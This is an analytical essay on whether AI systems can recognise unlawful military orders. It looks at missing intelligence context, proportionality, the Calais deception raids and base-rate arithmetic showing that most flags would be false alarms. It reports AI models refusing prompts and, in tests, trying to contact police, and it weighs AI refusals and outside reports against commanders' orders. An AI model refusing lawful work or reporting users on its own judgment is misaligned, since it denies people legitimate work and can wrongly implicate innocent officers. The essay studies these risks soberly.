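# Missing Context and Base Rates in Machine Judgments That a Military Order Is Unlawful

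## What a machine judges when it calls an order unlawful

Soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders, and in most countries a soldier who carries out a plainly criminal one can face trial for it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of the work between a commander's decision and its execution, from drafting plans to picking out targets. Some people propose that these systems should take on a version of the soldier's duty by objecting to an unlawful order, refusing it, or reporting it to someone outside the chain of command. An order is unlawful in this sense if carrying it out would break the law that binds the force, judged on the facts that this law makes relevant. Deciding what a machine should do about such an order first requires knowing whether it can recognise one.

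### One order, from commander to operator

Suppose a division commander expects an enemy brigade to attack within the week and wants to cut off its ammunition supply first. Soldiers call that purpose, together with the situation she wants to bring about, the commander's intent. Her planners draft several ways to achieve it. An informant says the enemy keeps artillery shells in a grain warehouse beside a railway siding in a small town, so one option is to destroy the warehouse. A targeting cell compares his report with drone footage and intercepted calls, estimates how many civilians live within reach of the blast, and chooses a bomb. A military lawyer reviews the file. The commander approves the strike, and a distant drone crew receives an order containing only coordinates, a weapon and a time window.

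AI could enter at any of these stages. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, announced a project named Agent Network in a January memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The project will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps between finding a target and hitting it. During planning, an assistant might help the commander's staff draft and compare options. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list operational planning among the reported military uses of Anthropic's language model, Claude, alongside intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

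Target-list software sorts imagery and reports and proposes objects to attack. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, helps identify targets, and its users include the US military and NATO's Allied Command Operations, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*.

A chatbot might be used at any point in this process. The Department of War memorandum also covers GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to commercial models at all classification levels. The lawyer or a junior analyst could ask such a chatbot about the warehouse. The last system in the process is the weapon's control software, which steers the drone and, in a fully autonomous weapon, would select and strike the target without a human approving the shot.

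These systems would receive different information about the same order. The planning assistant may have the commander's intent but none of the last-minute footage, while the control software may have the footage but not the intent. A chatbot has whatever the user typed, plus any files the user's account can open.

### The rules an attack can break

The most detailed treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Its basic rule, distinction (Article 48), requires a force to direct its operations only against military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and whose destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A warehouse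 that holds a town's grain does not qualify, but it would if the enemy filled it with artillery shells.

Military necessity is the older principle that permits only force that is needed to defeat the enemy and that the law does not otherwise forbid. No article of the Protocol defines it, though the requirement of a definite military advantage includes part of it.

Attacking a genuine military objective may still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If forty families live right beside the warehouse, the commander has to weigh their likely deaths against what the loss of the shells would do to the enemy brigade. The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgment to what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available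 beforehand, so a strike does not become unlawful merely because it kills more people than anyone could have foreseen.

The precautions in Article 57 are duties of care. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. The force must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies to the drone crew as well as the planners. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds.

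More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey, among others, have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, still obliges these states to respect distinction and proportionality, but they sometimes interpret the details differently from the treaty's parties. A machine that judges an order therefore needs information about which state issued it.

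An order can also satisfy all these rules and still break domestic law. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. A commander who sent troops to arrest burglars without that authority would be giving an unlawful order, even though it involved no combat.

### Lawful, unlawful and unclear

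Some orders are plainly lawful, such as an order to shell a column of enemy tanks crossing an empty desert. At the other extreme, an order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality is obvious to an ordinary person without further inquiry. The standard example is an order to shoot prisoners. Orders are usually presumed lawful, but this presumption does not apply to manifestly unlawful ones.

An order may be neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, either because facts are missing or because lawyers disagree about the law. The drone crew over the warehouse may see only people carrying sacks through a door, which makes the order look like an attack on a food store. The informant's report might remove the doubt if the crew had it. In other cases, competent lawyers disagree even with all the facts in front of them, so more footage would not settle the question. An example is an order to bomb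 tanker trucks carrying oil that the enemy sells abroad to pay for its war. The US government holds that objects which sustain an enemy's war effort can be military objectives. Many lawyers elsewhere reply that money from oil is too remote from the fighting to make the trucks military objectives.

"Ambiguous" describes what someone knows about an order, or how far lawyers agree about it, not a third legal status. The warehouse strike may well be lawful or unlawful given all the facts, even if the crew cannot tell which. An unlawful order can also look lawful. The order against the tanks, for example, would look the same if their crews had surrendered ten minutes earlier.

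A machine's output can be a weak claim, that an order may be unlawful, or a strong one, that it is unlawful. If an ambiguous order turns out to be lawful, the weak claim is still a fair description of it, but the strong claim is wrong.

### Noticing and acting

Either output counts as a flag, regardless of what anyone then does with it. A planning assistant that notes a doubt is making a claim about the order. For example, it might add a line under the draft option to bomb the warehouse, saying that the latest imagery shows grain deliveries and that someone should confirm the building's use.

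A machine might also act on such a claim. It might ask a legal adviser, whom Article 82 of the Protocol already requires states to make available to commanders when necessary. It might refuse, so that the assistant stops drafting or the control software does not release the bomb. Or it might make an outside report, meaning that it flags the order to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, a legislature, a court or the press.

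The distinction matters because some mistakes do much more harm than others, so evidence strong enough to justify a note may be far too weak to justify a refusal. A mistaken note wastes a few minutes of a staff officer's time. If a chatbot mistakenly refuses, the officer has to go back to doing the work by hand, but the same refusal by a weapon's control software could leave soldiers under fire without support. A mistaken outside report could expose a live operation or implicate a commander who did nothing wrong.

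A machine can also refuse a request without claiming that it is unlawful, or flag a request without refusing it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Such a refusal does not require a judgment about the law. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene or alter the model's behaviour, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. A risk score is not a finding of illegality, but the safeguard is evidence that engineers can build a system that detects risky prompts without acting on them.

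### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026, in a dispute over how far a supplier may limit the US military's use of its model. In the January memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

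Anthropic's policy for the department had constraints of this kind. It already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In negotiations that began in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

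On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". When the deadline came, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its contracts. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

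The district court in California ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

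The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the statute before the appeals court does not require hostile intent, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It was enough that Claude might prove unreliable. The judges had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The second item is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. For machines that judge orders, the most consequential part of the ruling may be its conclusion about training, because training is also where a developer would instil any tendency to object to unlawful orders. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW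 Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain operations, even though the company cannot access the model after delivery.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to decline, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court was likely to grant it. The department has meanwhile turned to other suppliers, announcing agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

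The department asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic objected because of reliability and gaps in the law, so the dispute was not about a machine that refused an unlawful order. It is relevant to such machines mainly because they might also refuse lawful orders by mistake. Refusing only unlawful orders would not deny the department any lawful use, but these mistakes would, and the appeals court has now accepted that the department may reasonably treat that prospect as a security risk.

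According to two objections, a machine would often mistake lawful orders for unlawful ones. The first is that an attack's legality often depends on plans and intelligence the machine doesn't have access to, so it will call orders unlawful that the full file would justify. The second is that if unlawful orders are rare among the orders it reviews, most of those it flags will be lawful, even if it judges individual orders fairly well.

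## The case that machines lack the facts that decide legality

The objection about missing context applies even to a system that could apply the rules on attacks as well as an experienced military lawyer. To judge an order telling a drone crew to destroy a warehouse, the system would still need to know what the enemy keeps there and what the commander expects to gain by destroying it. The commander's staff collects such facts over days, but the order leaves them out. A system that judges the order when the crew receives it therefore lacks most of the facts that led to it.

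### The facts behind each rule

The gap differs from rule to rule, because each rule tends to turn on a different fact.

| Legal question | Fact that often decides it | Who usually has that fact | What the order and a sensor feed show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target a military objective? | How the enemy uses the object, or plans to use it | Intelligence analysts and the targeting cell | A building, and the people and vehicles outside it |
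| Is the force necessary? | What the enemy will probably do next, and whether less force would stop it | The commander and her operations staff | The scale of the destruction |
| Has a person shown hostile intent, or lost protection in some other way? | Who the person is, and what the act is for | Intelligence analysts and troops on the ground | Movements, and objects in the person's hands |
| Is the civilian harm excessive? | The military advantage that the commander anticipates | The commander and her planners | A partial count of the people nearby |

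An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, use or purpose. Nature is the easiest of these for a sensor to detect, since objects such as tanks are recognizable by their appearance. Walls and roofs often hide an object's use. Purpose means intended future use, so there may be nothing to photograph yet. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, gives an example from a US Naval War College workshop, where military lawyers from four countries and academic experts worked through a war involving two invented states and a rebel group. If the rebels' intelligence indicated that the army would very probably start using a civilian airport, the facilities supporting that use would already be military objectives.

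The rule for doubtful cases makes a poorly informed system more error-prone. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes a presumption that the department added to its manual in 2023. Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This works for someone who has the intelligence file, but a system without the informant's report would have to presume that the warehouse is a food store. The more faithfully it followed the rule, the more often it would flag strikes whose justification lay in files it could not open.

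The attacker's aim can matter as much as the enemy's. In another of the workshop's situations, an air force proposes to drop low-blast bombs on farmland near a militia-held area. Civilians there have ignored earlier warnings, and the air force hopes the explosions will persuade them to leave before the real attack. A sensor feed would show bombs falling on crops, with no soldier in sight. Schmitt nevertheless concludes that the bombing would not legally count as an attack, mainly because its purpose is to spare civilians rather than harm the adversary, although he cautions that individual participants did not accept every conclusion. If the air force instead wanted to deprive the population of food, the same bombing would be unlawful, because Article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids destroying crops for that purpose.

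The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and judging whether they do requires a forecast of what the enemy will do. The best-known ruling on this point comes from the Hostages case, which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. In October 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's army was retreating from Soviet forces through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. He had the population removed and the houses burned so that his pursuers would find no winter shelter. The Soviet army did not follow far, and the tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well look unnecessary. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because the situation as it appeared to him allowed an honest conclusion that the destruction was necessary. Film of Finnmark would have shown burning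 homes and no pursuers, but not the pursuit that Rendulic expected, which decided the charge.

Hostile intent is a term from rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. It usually means a threat of imminent force, and troops may fire in self-defence at a person who shows it. Under the Protocol, the test is instead whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose guidance Schmitt summarises, requires among other things that the act be designed to harm one side in support of the other. A picture of the act may not show what it was designed to do. A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb, but Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that road crews in some countries dig at night because it is cooler, and that farmers may carry guns to protect livestock. The article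 is about software that misidentifies civilians as fighters. A system that reviews orders could make the opposite error and classify an attack on a bomb-layer as unlawful because he looks like a road worker.

Some attacks are lawful even when the target has no hostile intent. The United States and Israel hold that a force may target any member of an organised armed group during an armed conflict, even one who is asleep. The ICRC would limit this to members whose continuing role is to fight. On either view, the legality of attacking a sleeping man depends on his membership or role, which a feed of him sleeping does not show. The US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 also led to arguments over who the dead were.

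### An advantage that the feed cannot show

Missing context affects proportionality most because the rule compares two quantities, and a sensor can measure at best one. A drone camera may help count the civilians around the warehouse, but it cannot show how losing the shells would affect the enemy brigade. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), the US Army and Marine Corps manual on land warfare, acknowledges that the rule often involves "difficult and subjective comparisons" even for commanders who know both quantities. Lawyers given the same file can also disagree about what is excessive.

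A system that lacks information about a strike's anticipated military advantage must assume a value for it. If its developers set that value at zero, every strike with an expected civilian death will look excessive. If they tell the system to assume that the commander has a sufficient reason, it will flag only strikes with enormous civilian harm. In both cases, the result depends mostly on the developers' assumption, so the flag contains little information about the particular order.

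The estimate of civilian harm in this comparison can also depend on intelligence. In the Naval War College scenario, a militia announces that it can jam and divert incoming missiles. The attacker's analysts dismiss this as propaganda until three missiles go astray and hit a fish market and two homes, killing or injuring dozens of people. Schmitt writes that the attacker must from then on account for the jamming when it estimates the harm from later strikes. A system with clear footage of an isolated militia position, but no report about the jammer, would underestimate the danger to people some distance away.

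Many states complicate matters further by measuring military advantage over an attack as a whole. Britain, Germany, Italy, Canada and Australia are among those that formally declared this when they joined the Protocol. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" military advantage. Dinstein, in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus in Bello*, calls this the dominant view.

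This affects a system that reviews one order at a time. Suppose the division commander also wants to destroy three bridges that carry ammunition to the enemy brigade, and her planners expect each strike to kill four civilians. The brigade can bring up all its supplies over any bridge that remains standing, so destroying only one or two would achieve almost nothing. A system that receives one of the three orders would compare four deaths with almost no advantage, while the commander compares twelve deaths with the isolation of a brigade. She has to count all twelve because she is counting the combined advantage of the strikes, but her comparison may still favour the attack even if each of the system's separate comparisons would not.

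A commander can count only so much as military advantage. Dinstein stresses that an attack as a whole is a finite event and must not be confused with the entire war. The advantage must also be definite, which Schmitt explains as perceptible and not merely speculative. A commander therefore cannot justify a strike by claiming that every blow brings victory closer. She needs a particular operation in which the strike has a particular role, and a reviewing system would need documents describing that operation.

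### Bombing Calais to land in Normandy

Diversionary bombing shows how knowing the wider plan can reverse a judgment about whether an order is lawful. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies tried to convince German commanders that the invasion would come further north-east, in the Pas-de-Calais. Real air raids supported this deception, code-named Fortitude. D-Day Overlord's *8th Air Force on D-Day* reproduces a US report on one operation four days before the landings. Every objective was in the Pas-de-Calais, and the stated purpose was to deceive the enemy about the assault area. *Coastal Batteries*, a page on a private history site, describes a British operation less than 36 hours before the landings, in which 259 aircraft attacked four gun positions. Three were deception targets in the Pas-de-Calais, and only the fourth, at Maisy, was near the invasion beaches.

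Dinstein, citing the lawyer Waldemar Solf, says an attacker may argue that a raid with no perceptible military advantage of its own was justified because it drew the enemy's attention to the wrong part of the front. He does not name Calais, but the 1944 raids fit his description.

In a hypothetical case judged by today's rules, Allied planners expect a raid on a gun battery near Calais to kill thirty residents of the village beside it. The invasion will take place in Normandy, far beyond the range of the guns. A system on the aircraft that has only the battery's coordinates and photographs would probably identify a military objective and treat the raid as preparation for a landing nearby, so it might well raise no flag. A planning assistant that has the landing plan but not the deception plan should flag the raid as disproportionate, because on those facts the guns don't threaten the invasion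 and the raid would kill thirty people for no military advantage. A system that has both plans can weigh the thirty deaths against the advantage of keeping German divisions around Calais while the Allies come ashore, and the raid may then be lawful.

The aircraft has the fewest facts and reaches the same verdict as the system that has all of them, although it is right largely by luck. The assistant has far more information than the aircraft, but not all of it, and reaches the wrong verdict. More context therefore does not steadily improve a system's verdicts, because one missing document can change the meaning of everything else in the file. The assistant's flag would also be dangerous to circulate, because explaining why the guns did not matter would mean stating where the invasion would take place.

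Such a deception can have real value. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* quotes the German fighter commander Adolf Galland as saying that the high command delayed sending fighters to France because it thought Normandy was a feint. Under modern rules, however, the raids' legality would depend on whether the planners had good grounds beforehand to expect that success, not on the success itself.

Deception also cannot make every target lawful. A plan to mislead the enemy could provide the military advantage that Article 52(2) requires, but it could not make an ordinary school contribute to the enemy's military action, which the article also requires. A system that did not know about the plan could still be right to object to a raid on the school if it had good evidence that the enemy was not using the school.

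### What the commander could have known

Courts have long judged commanders by the information available to them beforehand. Rendulic's acquittal is an early example, though the tribunal emphasised his honesty more than the quality of his assessment. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a stricter test in its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. A commander who carelessly ignores reports she has received fails this test even if she is sincere.

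Several states made similar declarations when they joined the Protocol. Under Britain's, for example, commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. Under the US manual, a commander's belief that the target is a military objective must be honest and reasonable. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* explains that she must genuinely hold that belief and use professional judgment in reaching it. Speculation is not enough, but the manual sets no fixed standard of proof and allows an attack when some doubt remains. How much doubt is acceptable depends partly on the time available, the danger to the commander's own troops and the advantage she expects from the attack. A system would also need those facts, even to decide whether a piece of evidence was too weak to justify an attack.

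Under this test, a reviewing system can also misjudge an order because it has more information than the commander. Suppose an ally's intercepted phone calls show that twenty refugee families moved into the warehouse last night. The system can search the intercepts, but the commander's staff cannot, and they found no sign of civilians in the latest footage. The system correctly predicts that the strike will kill the families. It would still be wrong to call the order unlawful, because the commander decided carefully on the information she could reasonably obtain. If the system reported her to an inspector general, the inspector general would be investigating someone who had complied with the law, even if the families died.

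The prediction would still be very valuable to the commander. If the system warns her about the families, the law will judge her next decision in light of that information. Article 57's duty to call off an excessive attack would then oblige her to reconsider the strike, and going ahead could be unlawful even though the original order was not. A warning about the families would therefore be more accurate and more useful than a verdict on the order.

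It can be hard to tell when information in a machine counts as available to a commander. If the intercepts were in a database that her own staff could have searched in a minute, her failure to look might be unreasonable. The declarations refer to information from all sources, but states drafted them long before commanders had software that could search millions of records. As armed forces connect such software to more of their intelligence, commanders will probably find it harder to argue that a fact in the system was unavailable to them. That would narrow the gap between what the machine can predict and what she is legally expected to foresee, but a gap would remain where secrecy rules keep the machine's information from her.

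### Whether more facts would be enough

Some scholars doubt that a machine could assess proportionality even with the complete file. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) combine engineering and legal perspectives on software that supports targeting decisions. They write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into such systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. They are concerned partly because no dataset can capture every aspect of a battlefield, where the terrain and the presence of civilians keep changing, and simulations cannot fully reproduce those conditions. They also worry that developers optimise systems for technical performance rather than legal compliance.

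Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law requires people who plan attacks to make qualitative assessments that depend on context, and warns against replacing these assessments with statistical inference. For instance, a classifier trained on past strikes might reproduce earlier commanders' decisions without showing whether those decisions were right.

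Both works are mainly about systems that help carry out attacks, but their argument also counts against systems that object to attacks. A machine that cannot establish that the expected harm is acceptable often cannot establish that it is excessive either, because both conclusions require the same comparison. The difficulty is greatest when the harm and the military advantage are close. Schmitt reads "excessive" as requiring a significant imbalance, so a machine would not need an exact exchange rate between lives and military advantage to recognise that an attack expected to kill hundreds of people to destroy one truck breaks the rule.

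The technical claim is also weaker than the claim about missing facts. Assaad and Dorsey qualify it with "arguably" and do not report a test in which a system received a full target file and failed to assess it. A language model can at least read a plan and describe its advantages in words, which older software for estimating blast damage could not do, but how well it weighs them has to be measured. A human lawyer without the plan would be just as unable to judge, so the claim about missing facts does not depend on any assumption about what machines can learn.

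### When a system has more than the order

The objection is strongest against a system that receives only an order and a sensor feed, but armed forces also use AI where much more information comes together. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System with Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Such a system might search imagery, intercepts, target files and lists of protected sites, while each officer who signs the file reads only part of it. The system would not necessarily have less context than the people it works for.

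However, access to a classified network does not give a system access to everything on it. Armed forces restrict deception plans and the identities of informants to small groups, and they have good reasons to keep both out of a system with thousands of users. Commanders also explain some of their intentions in conversation and never write them down. The assistant in the Calais example had almost the whole plan but lacked the part that security officers would guard most closely. The data a system does have may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that inferences from incomplete or contaminated data can look reliable to the people using them.

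A system can also request the information it lacks. It could ask what evidence shows that the enemy stores shells in the warehouse it has been ordered to bomb, and an officer could attach the informant's report. This would fit existing practice. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* lists the US manual's examples of precautions, which include gathering more information, checking whether the supporting information is reliable and reviewing targets that commanders approved earlier. When a staff has days to plan a strike, such a question would cause little delay.

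Questions are less useful in a firefight. The Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 changes, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, affirms that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment. Secrecy can also prevent an answer. An officer may be able to say only that the raid on the battery has a purpose he cannot disclose, and the system must then decide how far to trust him.

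When an order really is unlawful, a system that asks for the missing facts may not be able to trust the answer, which will usually come from the same chain of command that gave the order. A commander who intends to kill civilians can type that the building is an enemy headquarters. The system would approve her order if it accepted every explanation, but rejecting them all would leave it judging without the facts. With wide access to independent records, it could check the explanation against them, for example by looking for an intercept that an officer cites. Asking is therefore much more valuable for such a system than for a chatbot that has only what the user types.

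Supporters of the objection are usually thinking of context that would justify a suspicious order. Hidden facts can also make an order that looks lawful unlawful, as with the order against tanks whose crews had just surrendered. A plan may also reveal an aim that the law does not accept. Dinstein writes that military advantage does not include forcing the other side to change its position in negotiations, and he rejects another scholar's view that it does. Suppose a file shows that planners expect only this benefit from bombing a power station. The pilot's order would give coordinates but not mention negotiations, so a system on the aircraft could not detect the problem, but a planning assistant with the file could.

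Missing context therefore causes missed violations as well as false alarms. If a commander discounts a system's objections because it does not have the plan, then for the same reason she should not treat the absence of an objection as evidence that her order is lawful.

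## The case that most flags would be false alarms

Even a system that could open every relevant file would make some mistakes. If few orders are unlawful, a small error rate on the many lawful ones can produce more false alarms than there are unlawful orders. This base-rate objection would apply equally to a human lawyer who checked every order.

People already worry about false alarms from AI systems that might report their users, but they usually don't give numbers. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to contact the police in tests, a commentary published by O'Reilly warned of "real false positives going through the roof" and predicted that many of the victims would be researchers or people who were just curious. The severity of the problem for military orders depends on the base rate of unlawful orders, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

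### From 10,000 orders to 209 flags

Suppose a system reviews 10,000 orders, 10 of which are unlawful (a base rate of 0.1%). The system flags 95% of the unlawful orders (its detection rate) and 2% of the lawful ones (its false-alarm rate). These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how often commanders give unlawful orders or how well any existing model performs.

On average, the system will flag 9.5 of the 10 unlawful orders. It will also flag 2% of the 9,990 lawful ones, or about 200. Only 9.5 of roughly 209 flags are right, so precision is about 4.5%. An officer who investigated every flag would review about 22 for each unlawful order she found.

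Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answer in general form. The probability that a flagged order is unlawful equals the share of all orders that are unlawful and draw a flag, divided by the share of all orders that draw a flag for any reason. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With the numbers above, this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 0.045.

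A system that detects 95% of unlawful orders would still be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag, because most flags come from the much larger group of lawful orders. Confusing the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the correct result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

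Overall accuracy can hide the problem. The system in the example judges about 98% of the 10,000 orders correctly, and its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but a system that never flagged anything would judge about 99.9% of them correctly.

### Where the false alarms come from

Some lawful orders are harder to judge than others, and a single false-alarm rate does not reflect this. A system should almost never flag an order to shell enemy tanks in an empty desert, but it might often flag an order to bomb a grain warehouse if it has not seen the informant's report about artillery shells inside. A more realistic example separates plainly lawful orders from ambiguous ones that are in fact lawful. The inputs are again illustrative.

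| Type of order | Number | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly lawful | 9,490 | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| Ambiguous but lawful | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Unlawful | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 169 |

Precision is about 5.6%. Of the 169 flags, 150 come from ambiguous orders, which make up only 5% of all orders. Eliminating every mistake on plainly lawful orders would raise precision only to about 6%, while reducing the share of ambiguous orders flagged from 30% to 1% would raise it to about 40%.

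The system mistakenly flags many ambiguous orders because it lacks the facts that would justify them. Unlawful orders are so rare that these false alarms far outnumber the correct flags.

Precision depends on how developers reach the 1%. They could give the system the informant's report and other missing facts, which would let it recognise that the warehouse strike is lawful. Or they could make it flag doubtful orders less often. Suppose five of the ten unlawful orders look exactly like the ambiguous lawful ones. With the second approach, the system would stop flagging almost all of those five as well. It would find fewer than five of the ten, and its precision would be about 25% rather than 40%.

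The table also shows why a false-alarm rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. The system's rate across all the lawful orders is about 1.6%. A developer who tested it only on plainly lawful orders would measure 0.1% and predict that about half its flags would be right, but in use about one in eighteen would be. If the force then moved from desert fighting into a city and the number of ambiguous orders doubled to 1,000, the share of flags that were right would fall to about 3%, with no change to the model.

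Having the system review only doubtful orders would do little to reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. Unlawful orders are presumably more common among doubtful ones, and in the example this restriction would leave 510 orders and raise the base rate from 0.1% to about 2%. Precision would still be only about 6%, because the system seldom flagged the excluded orders anyway.

For some ambiguous orders, it may also be unclear whether a flag is a false alarm. The example assumes that all 500 orders are lawful on the full facts, but competent lawyers sometimes disagree about the law, as they do about bombing tanker trucks that carry oil for export. In such cases, one government could consider a flag a false alarm while another considers it correct.

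### What would raise precision

The simpler example, with one false-alarm rate for all lawful orders, makes it easier to see how much each input matters.

| Change to the example | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
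| Base rate of 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| Stricter threshold: detection 60%, false alarms 0.2% | 6 | 20 | 23% |

Better detection would hardly change precision, because the system already finds nearly all the unlawful orders. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. For half the flags to be right, that rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, or one mistake per thousand lawful orders. As a rule of thumb, a system with good detection reaches 50% precision when its false-alarm rate roughly equals the base rate. If only one order in 100,000 were unlawful, reaching 50% would require a false-alarm rate of about one mistake per 100,000 lawful orders.

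Such low rates are hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a system's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 lawful orders without a single false alarm. Ambiguous orders would also have to be as common in the test as among the orders the system would later review.

The base rate strongly affects precision, but developers cannot control it. If one order in ten were unlawful, the same system would have a precision of about 84%. A flag would therefore deserve much more trust in a force that routinely commits crimes than in a disciplined one. However, the officers who receive flags in a criminal force may be the people giving the unlawful orders, and they have little reason to tell anyone else how high the base rate is. The actual rate of unlawful orders is an empirical question.

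Developers can also change the threshold, which is how suspicious an order must look before the system flags it. If the system's ability to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones stays the same, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unlawful orders, and a looser one does the reverse. In the last row of the table, a stricter threshold raises precision fivefold to 23%, but the system misses four of the ten unlawful orders, up from about 0.5 on average.

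### Asking the model again

A staff officer who doubts a flag might give the model the same order a second time. If the errors in the two answers were independent, the model would flag about nine of the ten unlawful orders twice but only about four of the 9,990 lawful ones, so about 69% of the orders flagged twice would be unlawful.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because asking the model again does not supply a missing fact. A model that mistakes the warehouse for a food store because it lacks the informant's report will make its second judgment without the report too. If missing facts caused every false alarm, the model would flag the same 200 lawful orders again and precision would stay near 4.5%.

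Using a different company's model might help more, but different models also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The paper also cites earlier research in which changing the prompt or adding randomness did not solve the problem of a single model's outputs being too similar.

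Whether a second opinion removes false alarms depends on how often the second model errs when the first one does, and agreement on a wrong answer does not measure that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* comes closer. It reports that on a test of legal knowledge, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. The vote should have done much better if the models' errors had been independent. The questions had fixed answers and did not concern military orders, so the figures only suggest how a panel of models might behave when it reviews a strike.

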